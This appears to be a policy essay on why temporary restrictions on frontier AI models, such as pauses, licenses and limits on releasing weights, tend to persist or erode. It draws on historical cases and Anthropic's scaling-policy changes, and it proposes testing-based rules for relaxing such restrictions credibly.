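One reason temporary restrictions persist is that officials fear blame for lifting them. People notice an attack that follows the end of a restriction much more readily than the benefits they missed while it lasted. Suppose that lifting a restriction would save 100 lives a year but create some chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. Lifting it saves lives on average as long as that chance is below 2%. An official who expects full blame for an attack, but credit for only a tenth of the lives saved, would wait until the chance was below 0.2%. The bias is weaker when the people who lose from the restriction are well organized and know what they are missing, because they can blame the official for keeping it.

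Established companies may also want a barrier to stay. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licenses and for export controls on frontier models, rules that favor companies that host their models. Some proposed rules exempt cheap models, but open developers face uncertain liability once their models outgrow the exemption. Commercial motives can be hard to separate from concern about safety. In August 2025 OpenAI approved the release of its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. This precaution was sensible, and it also protected OpenAI's paid product. But companies rarely want barriers that apply to themselves. OpenAI opposed government approval of its own customers in June 2026, and a month later it signed the open letter in favor of open weights.

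Restrictions also create organizations that depend on them. In the Mercatus Center's account of Higgs's work, crises leave behind new bureaus, larger budgets and a changed view of what government is for. Higgs writes in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that opportunists inside and outside government take part in every phase of this process. An office that licensed AI models would employ testers and lawyers, and consultants would charge companies for help applying. If a minister later asked whether the licenses were still necessary, the best-informed people would be the office's staff. Their advice might be honest and correct, but few of them would gain from recommending that the office close.

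Finally, the conditions for lifting a restriction can become harder to meet, even if nobody intends it. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months and one large randomized trial later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) explains that stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

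A developer in this position may never get the evidence it needs to remove a safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving these protections and sets no condition for ending them. Keeping them may well be right, and Anthropic can still make them more precise, as it says it did with Fable 5.2. It would be a clearer sign of entrenchment if a company raised the standard for the same model, for example by keeping an old model's weights private because its newest model was dangerous.

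### Controls that grow with each capability

Kapoor and Narayanan worry more that governments will keep adding to a rule than that the rule itself will survive. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger justification for each of these features a measure has.

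Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, want society to use any time that restrictions gain to build defenses, though they expect this to be a few months at most. They accept that testing models before release could help. But a government that wants to keep a capability out of reach permanently would have to restrict open models and even require licenses for hosted access to capable ones. It might end up deciding which AI research people may publish. Governments could build their controls on nuclear weapons around one scarce material, enriched uranium, and did not have to rebuild them every few years. AI has no such bottleneck, and each new capability would bring new demands for control. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask anyone who proposes restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

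This is a slippery-slope argument, and one of its own examples shows that governments can stop partway. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. But another of the argument's examples, the growth of FBI surveillance in response to terrorism with dynamite, was a lasting expansion.

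One explanation of why governments like restrictions is troubling for this strategy because it implies that restrictions can prolong themselves. A president can restrict a few AI companies without Congress, and putting the burden on the companies that created the risk is satisfying. Preparing hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not good at. Once a restriction is in place, officials can feel less urgency about the slow defensive work that would make it unnecessary, leaving the country still unprepared when they next consider lifting it.

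People could also live under restrictions permanently even if each one ended. The average number in force is the number introduced each year times their average length in years. If a government restricted two new models a year for 18 days each, restrictions would be in force about 10% of the time. If each restriction lasted 38 months, about six would be in force at a time.

### The pause on virus research

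The figure of 38 months comes from a US pause on research funding. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and said the pause would last until it had adopted a new policy on such research. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing these experiments before funding them, and the government lifted the pause.

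This restriction ended when its stated condition was met, which is evidence against the strongest form of the entrenchment objection. But the government only had to agree on a review procedure. It did not have to show that laboratories leaked less often or that the country could contain an outbreak. Agreeing on the procedure still took more than three years, even though such a condition is easier to meet than a readiness trigger.

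The framework did not settle the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump again paused funding for dangerous virus research, and in the same order he told officials to replace the rules on DNA screening. The new pause was also to last until officials completed a new policy. A restriction can return after it ends, so anyone who plans years of work around its end has to allow for that.

### Export controls on encryption

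Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the government restricted exports of the software, proposed that all of it have a back door for investigators, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his own. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts.

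These controls had no stated condition for ending, and outside pressure ended most of them. Kapoor and Narayanan credit both court rulings and executive action. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, and in January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export most commercial encryption products. Some licensing and reporting requirements remain, as Higgs's theory would predict.

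The government relaxed its restrictions on encryption before the police had found another way to investigate criminals who used it. By then, software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, and online shops and banks needed it, so those harmed by the restrictions were easy to identify and could afford lawyers. A restriction that mainly harmed future patients or volunteer programmers would have fewer effective opponents.

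### Anthropic's pause pledge

A restriction can also end before its conditions are met. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it first published in 2023 for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the measures weren't ready. Anthropic had never had to pause under the pledge, so it dropped a promise of future restriction rather than a restriction already in force.

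The earlier policy had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute, trace it from a narrow clause about extreme emergencies in 2023 to a broader one about less careful competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the safeguards a dangerous model needs | Do not train or deploy the model | Weigh the risks against the benefits and publish the reasoning |
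| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, but must admit the risk and press for regulation | No general duty to hold back |
| It has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Do not proceed without safeguards | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Do not proceed without safeguards | Delay until it matches them |

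The new policy's remaining delays apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. A model could presumably help someone make a biological weapon without reaching that level. Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards against such misuse and extend them to more kinds of request, but it does not promise a delay.

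Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found the thresholds hard to apply because the evidence on biological risk was unclear. It doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements, and cites RAND's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible." Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years.

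Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to pay for expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason to conclude otherwise. A readiness trigger would create the same temptation for any company that measured readiness and profited from the result.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making future agreements among companies and governments harder, but that an open change of policy is still better than a quiet violation later. Chris Painter, who directs the testing organization METR, considered the change understandable and liked the new public reports. But he warned of "frog-boiling," in which a company without firm limits justifies one small step after another,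 according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing similar reports, though they came to see the change more favorably than at first.

Critics also dispute what a pause would have achieved. Anthropic says its thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks. A commenter on the LessWrong essay replied that the company had hardly tried, since it could have announced that its models were becoming dangerous and asked governments and competitors to act. Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a credible warning. Karnofsky expects that most people would have seen a pause on such uncertain evidence as a false alarm. Nobody has tested either prediction, because Anthropic never paused under the old policy.

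The company was also under pressure from the Pentagon that February, and Engadget linked that pressure to the change. But Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the Pentagon's campaign is unlikely to have been the main cause. Competition is a better explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

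Anthropic still held models back after dropping the pledge. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and Scripps News reported that in November it paused the general release of new frontier models. In the essay announcing this pause, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable," but he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Williams and Freund had said in the spring that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should advocate more strongly for measures of this kind. A voluntary pause may protect people as well as a promised one while it lasts, but outsiders have less reason to count on it.

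### Restrictions that wear away

Supporters of restricting first have a good reply to the entrenchment objection: AI restrictions wear away by themselves. Once an open model matches a restricted one, attackers can use the open model and paying customers can switch to it. A company that keeps its restriction then loses business without protecting many people. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect constant erosion, but they conclude that governments shouldn't rely on restrictions.

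The reply is more convincing for companies than for governments. A company loses money every month it restricts its own model, and it can change its rules quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite. The fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Legislators don't lose sales by keeping a restriction, and they need a majority to repeal a law.

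A law restricting an AI model can outlast its usefulness. Suppose the law lasts 38 months, as the first pause on virus research did, but attackers find a substitute for the model after six months. For the remaining 32 months, the law restricts only people who obey it or can't get the substitute.

Governments can also restrict the substitute, as American officials considered doing with Kimi K3. A company tends to drop its limit as the limit becomes less effective, but a government may extend its own. This is the strongest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case, because the escalation they predict begins when the original restriction stops working.

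Erosion by competitors keeps a company's restrictions from becoming permanent, but it can also end them before defenses are ready. A substitute appears when a competitor finishes training it, whether or not hospitals have updated their software. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could suddenly defeat restrictions, and that the damage would be worse if society had relied on the restrictions and neglected its defenses.

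### What these cases can prove

The pause on virus research, most of the encryption controls and the order on Fable 5 all ended, so governments do sometimes lift restrictions, but these cases are weak evidence of how often. If each restriction had a 56% chance of ending, the break-even figure from the illustration, three chosen at random would all end about 18% of the time. These three were also not chosen at random. People remember the fight over encryption partly because the government lost, while a minor rule that has stayed in force for 30 years attracts no attention. Higgs's examples have the opposite bias, since he was explaining why government grew.

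The Anthropic case shows that a company can withdraw a pledge before meeting its conditions, but not whether the pledge would have held if competitors had made similar ones. It also suggests that an unattainable condition is dangerous, because those burdened by the restriction are likely to abandon it and those who would be blamed for lifting it are likely to keep it indefinitely.

To estimate how often temporary restrictions end, researchers would need a complete list, such as every restriction that American agencies described as temporary during the 1990s. They could then record the stated condition for ending each restriction, whether and when it ended, and whether anyone had met the condition by then.

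## Rules that would make relaxation credible

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used houses on a floodplain to illustrate a problem with promises about future policy. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will not pay for flood protection. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People who expect this ignore the announcement and build.

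A temporary restriction on AI can be hard to end if people expect it to be extended. Suppose a government restricts a hacking model for a year and tells hospitals to secure their systems by then. If many hospitals aren't ready when the year ends, extending the restriction looks better than exposing their patients. Hospitals that foresee this have less reason to hurry, which makes an extension more likely. A rule that lifts the restriction only when hospitals are ready can make the problem worse, because they know in advance that the restriction will continue if they aren't.

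The promise can also fail if whoever made it relaxes the restrictions too early. Commey points out that a company's own interests can favor relaxing too late or too early. Hosted access protects its subscription revenue and its data on users, whether or not defenders gain any time. Publishing the weights can make its model an industry standard or undercut a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse. Companies that support rules for their competitors can also be suspected of self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, which critics such as David Sacks say could amount to regulatory capture.

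A credible rule has to penalize whoever controls the restriction for lifting it too early or keeping it too long. A company's own policy does little to penalize either mistake, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Laws and contracts are harder to change, but that also makes them slower to correct.

### Five proposals

In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute proposed giving AI companies antitrust protection if they publish open-weight models on a schedule. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that the better developers can demonstrate a model's safety, the more openly they could release it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections. Commey lists work that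 defenders should finish before a public release. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust protection for open weights | Independent evaluators | Risk tests of each model | A predictable schedule |
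| Tiers of openness | Developers, using thresholds set by AI safety institutes and specialists | A documented argument that release is safe | No date |
| Licenses with free-speech protections | An agency, and then a court | The agency's case for refusing | A short fixed period |
| Commey's milestones | The laboratory | Tested patches and protected systems | When the work is done |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support | No date |

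### Paying companies to publish

Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and AI companies say this hampers their work on security. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems. Felstead (2025) similarly warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing. The companies are asking Congress for a safe harbor, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against threats such as distillation.

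The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* proposes that the government require companies that claim the safe harbor to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests. This requirement addresses the commitment problem better than a promise does, provided that a company loses its protection if it stops releasing models.

The exchange could fail when a release is due and the model doesn't pass. The company then has to miss the date or pressure the evaluators. It could also prepare a weak model that is sure to pass, but few people would choose that over a Chinese one. The Manhattan Institute wants models that are strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, are safe enough to publish and don't threaten companies' intellectual property. It argues that a model can meet all three conditions but acknowledges that the range of suitable models is narrow.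 If the best Chinese open model can already carry out dangerous attacks, an American model that beats it probably can too.

### Conditions without a date

*Beyond the Binary* proposes leaving most models open. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold, its developer could limit downloads to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a controlled sandbox without getting its weights. To justify a more open release, the developer could present a safety case, a set of specific claims about the model with the evidence and reasoning behind them.

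The proposal gives no numerical thresholds, and experts may find it hard to agree on any. *Beyond the Binary* describes two 2025 reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies and RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialized design tools and RAND on general language models, and RAND presented the danger as much more urgent. Officials relying on the National Academies report might only monitor the risk, while those relying on RAND's might restrict models immediately.

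Whoever wants to publish a model would always bear the burden of proof. If David Krueger is right that current tests can show danger but not safety, a strict safety institute might never approve a powerful model. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models may never be safe enough to release. The tier for credentialed researchers could instead be too permissive, because a single leaked copy would make the weights public.

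The superintelligence statement has no agreed measure of whether its conditions for lifting the ban have been met. If 70% of surveyed AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, supporters of lifting the ban could claim a consensus, and opponents could reply that 30% is a lot of dissent about a possible extinction. Measured public support would depend on how pollsters worded the question. A short statement doesn't have to contain the details of a law, and demanding proof in advance is reasonable when failure could be permanent. But a government that adopted the ban would have to appoint somebody to judge whether the conditions had been met. Depending on the choice, the ban could last forever or end as soon as a government that wanted to lift it declared a consensus.

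### Licenses, deadlines and courts

Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants free-speech protections in any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court required such protections where a state board had to approve films before theaters could show them. It held that a censor must either issue a license or go to court within a brief, fixed period, that the court must rule promptly, and that the censor must prove its case.

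An agency that licensed model weights under these rules might have 60 days to approve a release or ask a judge to stop it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had none of these protections, and *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (The Eternally Radical Idea, 2026) criticized it as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Court review also requires published standards. The White House doesn't plan to publish its framework for the 30-day review of new models, according to Semafor's *View*, so a company would struggle to show that officials had misapplied it.

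It is unclear whether courts would require such protections for model weights. An appeals court ruled against the licensing of encryption code in 1999, but SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* notes that the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing it never finished. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that later Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models at all.

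A deadline also needs a default for when the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework under which CAISI must test new models but can't block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI doesn't finish in time. If CAISI could test 12 models a year and companies submitted 20, eight could be released untested. But if developers had to wait for CAISI to finish, the agency could block a model by never completing the test.

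If the agency misses its deadline for deciding on a release, the default should depend on whether the release is reversible. Hosted access can open to the public, because the agency can still close it later. Released weights can't be recalled, so the case should go to a judge who can order the agency to decide. This protects the developer less than *Freedman* would, and a court that considered weights speech might not accept it.

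### Milestones and reasons to look again

Commey wants a defender-first window to depend on finished work, including repairs to the open-source components that other software relies on. Before the release, the laboratory would also state in a memorandum which groups the restriction affects, how likely each is to get the capability anyway, and which events would reopen the decision. Commey suggests four such events: new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised defenses.

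However, the laboratory would judge its own progress, and some milestones, such as patching abandoned projects, may be impossible to reach. A final date would prevent those projects from delaying everyone else, but the laboratory might then publish while their software is still vulnerable.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. How often rules are renewed depends partly on who has to act. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. It let those two lapse in March 2020 when lawmakers could not agree on new terms. Congress also let the 1994 ban on assault weapons expire after ten years.

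Renewal is easier when one person can do it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

Legal scholars disagree about how useful sunset clauses are. Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can learn from experience before deciding whether to renew them. In a 2006 study of expiring tax provisions, Rebecca Kysar worried that each renewal gives lawmakers another chance to extract support from interest groups. Congress extended the research tax credit more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Well-known cases like this one aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often lawmakers would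 renew an AI restriction. But Kysar's objection seems likely to apply, since large AI companies, unlike volunteer maintainers, can lobby at every renewal.

### Triggers, testers and the burden of proof

An automatic trigger changes a restriction when a measurement reaches a set level, so nobody has to take the blame for lifting it. The United States has used one for unemployment benefits since 1970. Workers get extra weeks of benefits when their state's unemployment rate is high and above its level in earlier years. By late 2010, unemployment had been high for so long that it was no longer rising, and many states were about to lose the extra weeks. Congress then let states compare the current rate with one from further back. Legislators can fix a badly designed trigger this way, but they can also change one that works as intended.

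A trigger for relaxing restrictions is only as reliable as the tests used to decide whether it has been met, and independent testers are scarce. Tech Policy Press says that CAISI's evaluations are not independent of the industry, and that METR gets early access to models and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that four outside organizations tested the company's open model Inkling before release. But when a developer arranges its own tests, the testers may have an incentive to give favorable results in the hope of more work. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier companies.

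Many tests will be inconclusive, and the burden of proof then determines whether a restriction stays. A rule could keep a new model restricted for the first year unless tests show that defenders are ready, and after that lift the restriction unless officials show it is still necessary. Reversing the burden makes sense because developers and officials know least about a model when it is new, and attackers are more likely to have a substitute after a year. But the passage of time alone shouldn't reverse the burden for publishing a model's weights, because publication is irreversible and shouldn't go ahead just because tests were inconclusive.

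Thinking Machines Lab would relax restrictions in steps, starting with options such as monitored access or access for vetted defenders. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports and use what it learns to decide on the next. It adds that the steps have to come quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant.

### An illustrative rule

The following hypothetical rule combines these parts. Suppose a government agency restricts a hosted model that can find and exploit software flaws. Access has three levels: a small vetted group, all verified defenders, and the public.

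- Every three months, independent testers use the newest model available to attack copies of 100 critical systems chosen at random. Ten or fewer break-ins count as a pass and more than 15 as a failure. Any other result leaves access unchanged.
- Two passes in a row widen access by one level, and a failure narrows it by one. Identified incident responders always keep emergency access, as Commey suggests, with records that somebody checks afterwards.
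- The restriction on hosted access lapses after 12 months unless the agency renews it and publishes reasons that a court can review.
- The weights stay private during those 12 months. The agency then has to make a separate decision about them, and a court can order it to decide if it is late.

Requiring two passes in a row makes defenders less likely to succeed by luck. Suppose testers could break into 12% of all critical systems. In a random sample of 100, they would break into ten or fewer, which counts as a pass, about one time in three. With four tests a year, defenders would have about an 80% chance of passing at least once but only a 26% chance of passing twice in a row.

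If defenders had really cut the break-in rate to 8%, they would have about a 92% chance of passing twice in a row within the year. The gap between the thresholds of ten and 15 prevents access from opening and closing at random. These defenders would fail about 18% of tests through bad luck without the gap, and less than 1% with it.

### When defenses improve

Suppose operators install patches steadily, and a stronger AI model becomes available to testers shortly before the last test of the year.

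| Month | Break-ins out of 100 | Result | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | Failure | Small vetted group |
| 6 | 9 | Pass | Small vetted group |
| 9 | 7 | Pass | All verified defenders |
| 12 | 19, with the stronger model | Failure | Small vetted group |

The rule works well until month 12, when the stronger model lowers measured readiness, as any new model that can find more flaws would. Most verified defenders then lose access to the old model just when they need help, even though it is no more dangerous than it was in month 9. If every new generation caused another failure, the agency could renew the restriction on the old model forever.

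Testing with the newest model is still a sensible precaution before publishing weights. For hosted access, testers should also report how many break-ins the restricted model itself achieves. If the number were still seven, the agency could keep access to the old model open and restrict only the new one.

### When a substitute appears abroad

Suppose a foreign company publishes an equally capable model in month 5, while testers can still break into 20 of the 100 systems. Under the rule as written, defenders can't use the restricted model yet because they aren't ready, even though attackers can download its equivalent. This could easily happen, since the rule can't widen access before month 6 and open models have recently matched closed ones at hacking after four to seven months.

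The rule therefore needs Commey's provision for reopening the decision when foreign weights appear. The agency should probably admit all verified defenders at once, since it can still exclude them later. The weights are a harder decision. Commey considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute and so gains nothing from the release. Publishing weights with safeguards is then better than keeping control if

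b + h − m > r × I

Here b is the yearly gain in benefits unrelated to security, h is the harm that newly equipped defenders prevent each year, and m is the harm done each year by amateurs enabled by the release. I is the one-time loss from an irreversible release, and r is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35.

If, for illustration, b, h and m are each 2 and I is 10, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3.5, so the agency should keep the weights private. These values might apply if the foreign model needed as many processors as Kimi K3, because few amateurs could run it. If it ran on a laptop, amateurs would already have much the same capability, and m might be only 0.25. The left side would then be 3.75, and publishing would be slightly better.

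Reviews that compare a new model with existing ones can lower standards over time. OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and Petropoulos and colleagues object that this standard is a "moving target." As with GPT-2, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The agency should therefore have testers try the same attacks on the new and existing models, and publish both the total risk and the risk a release would add.

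### When somebody games the measure

Suppose a country has 4,000 critical systems, and operators volunteer 1,000 of them for testing. Testers can break into 8% of the volunteered systems and 30% of the rest. If an AI company that wants wider access persuades the agency to test only volunteered systems, testers can expect eight break-ins in a sample of 100, and two passes in a row are likely. The rate across all 4,000 systems is 24.5%, so a random sample of them would almost certainly fail the test. This is a Goodhart effect like those in DNA screening, and the rule's random sample prevents it only if the agency can require every operator to take part.

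Officials who want to keep the restriction can also game the test. They could ask testers to concentrate on the oldest hospital systems, or renew the restriction each year with the same vague paragraph about national security. The history of the Iran emergency suggests that requiring a published notice is a weak limit by itself. The agency should also have to set the sampling method before each year's tests and address the results in its stated reasons, so that judges have something specific to review. Even then, judges often defer to the government on national security.

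An annual audit by a second team, drawing its own sample, could uncover either kind of manipulation. If access had widened too far, the agency could narrow it the same day, but it could not stop attackers from using what they had already learned. If it had approved publishing the weights because of the same false score, it could only warn the operators and help them patch.
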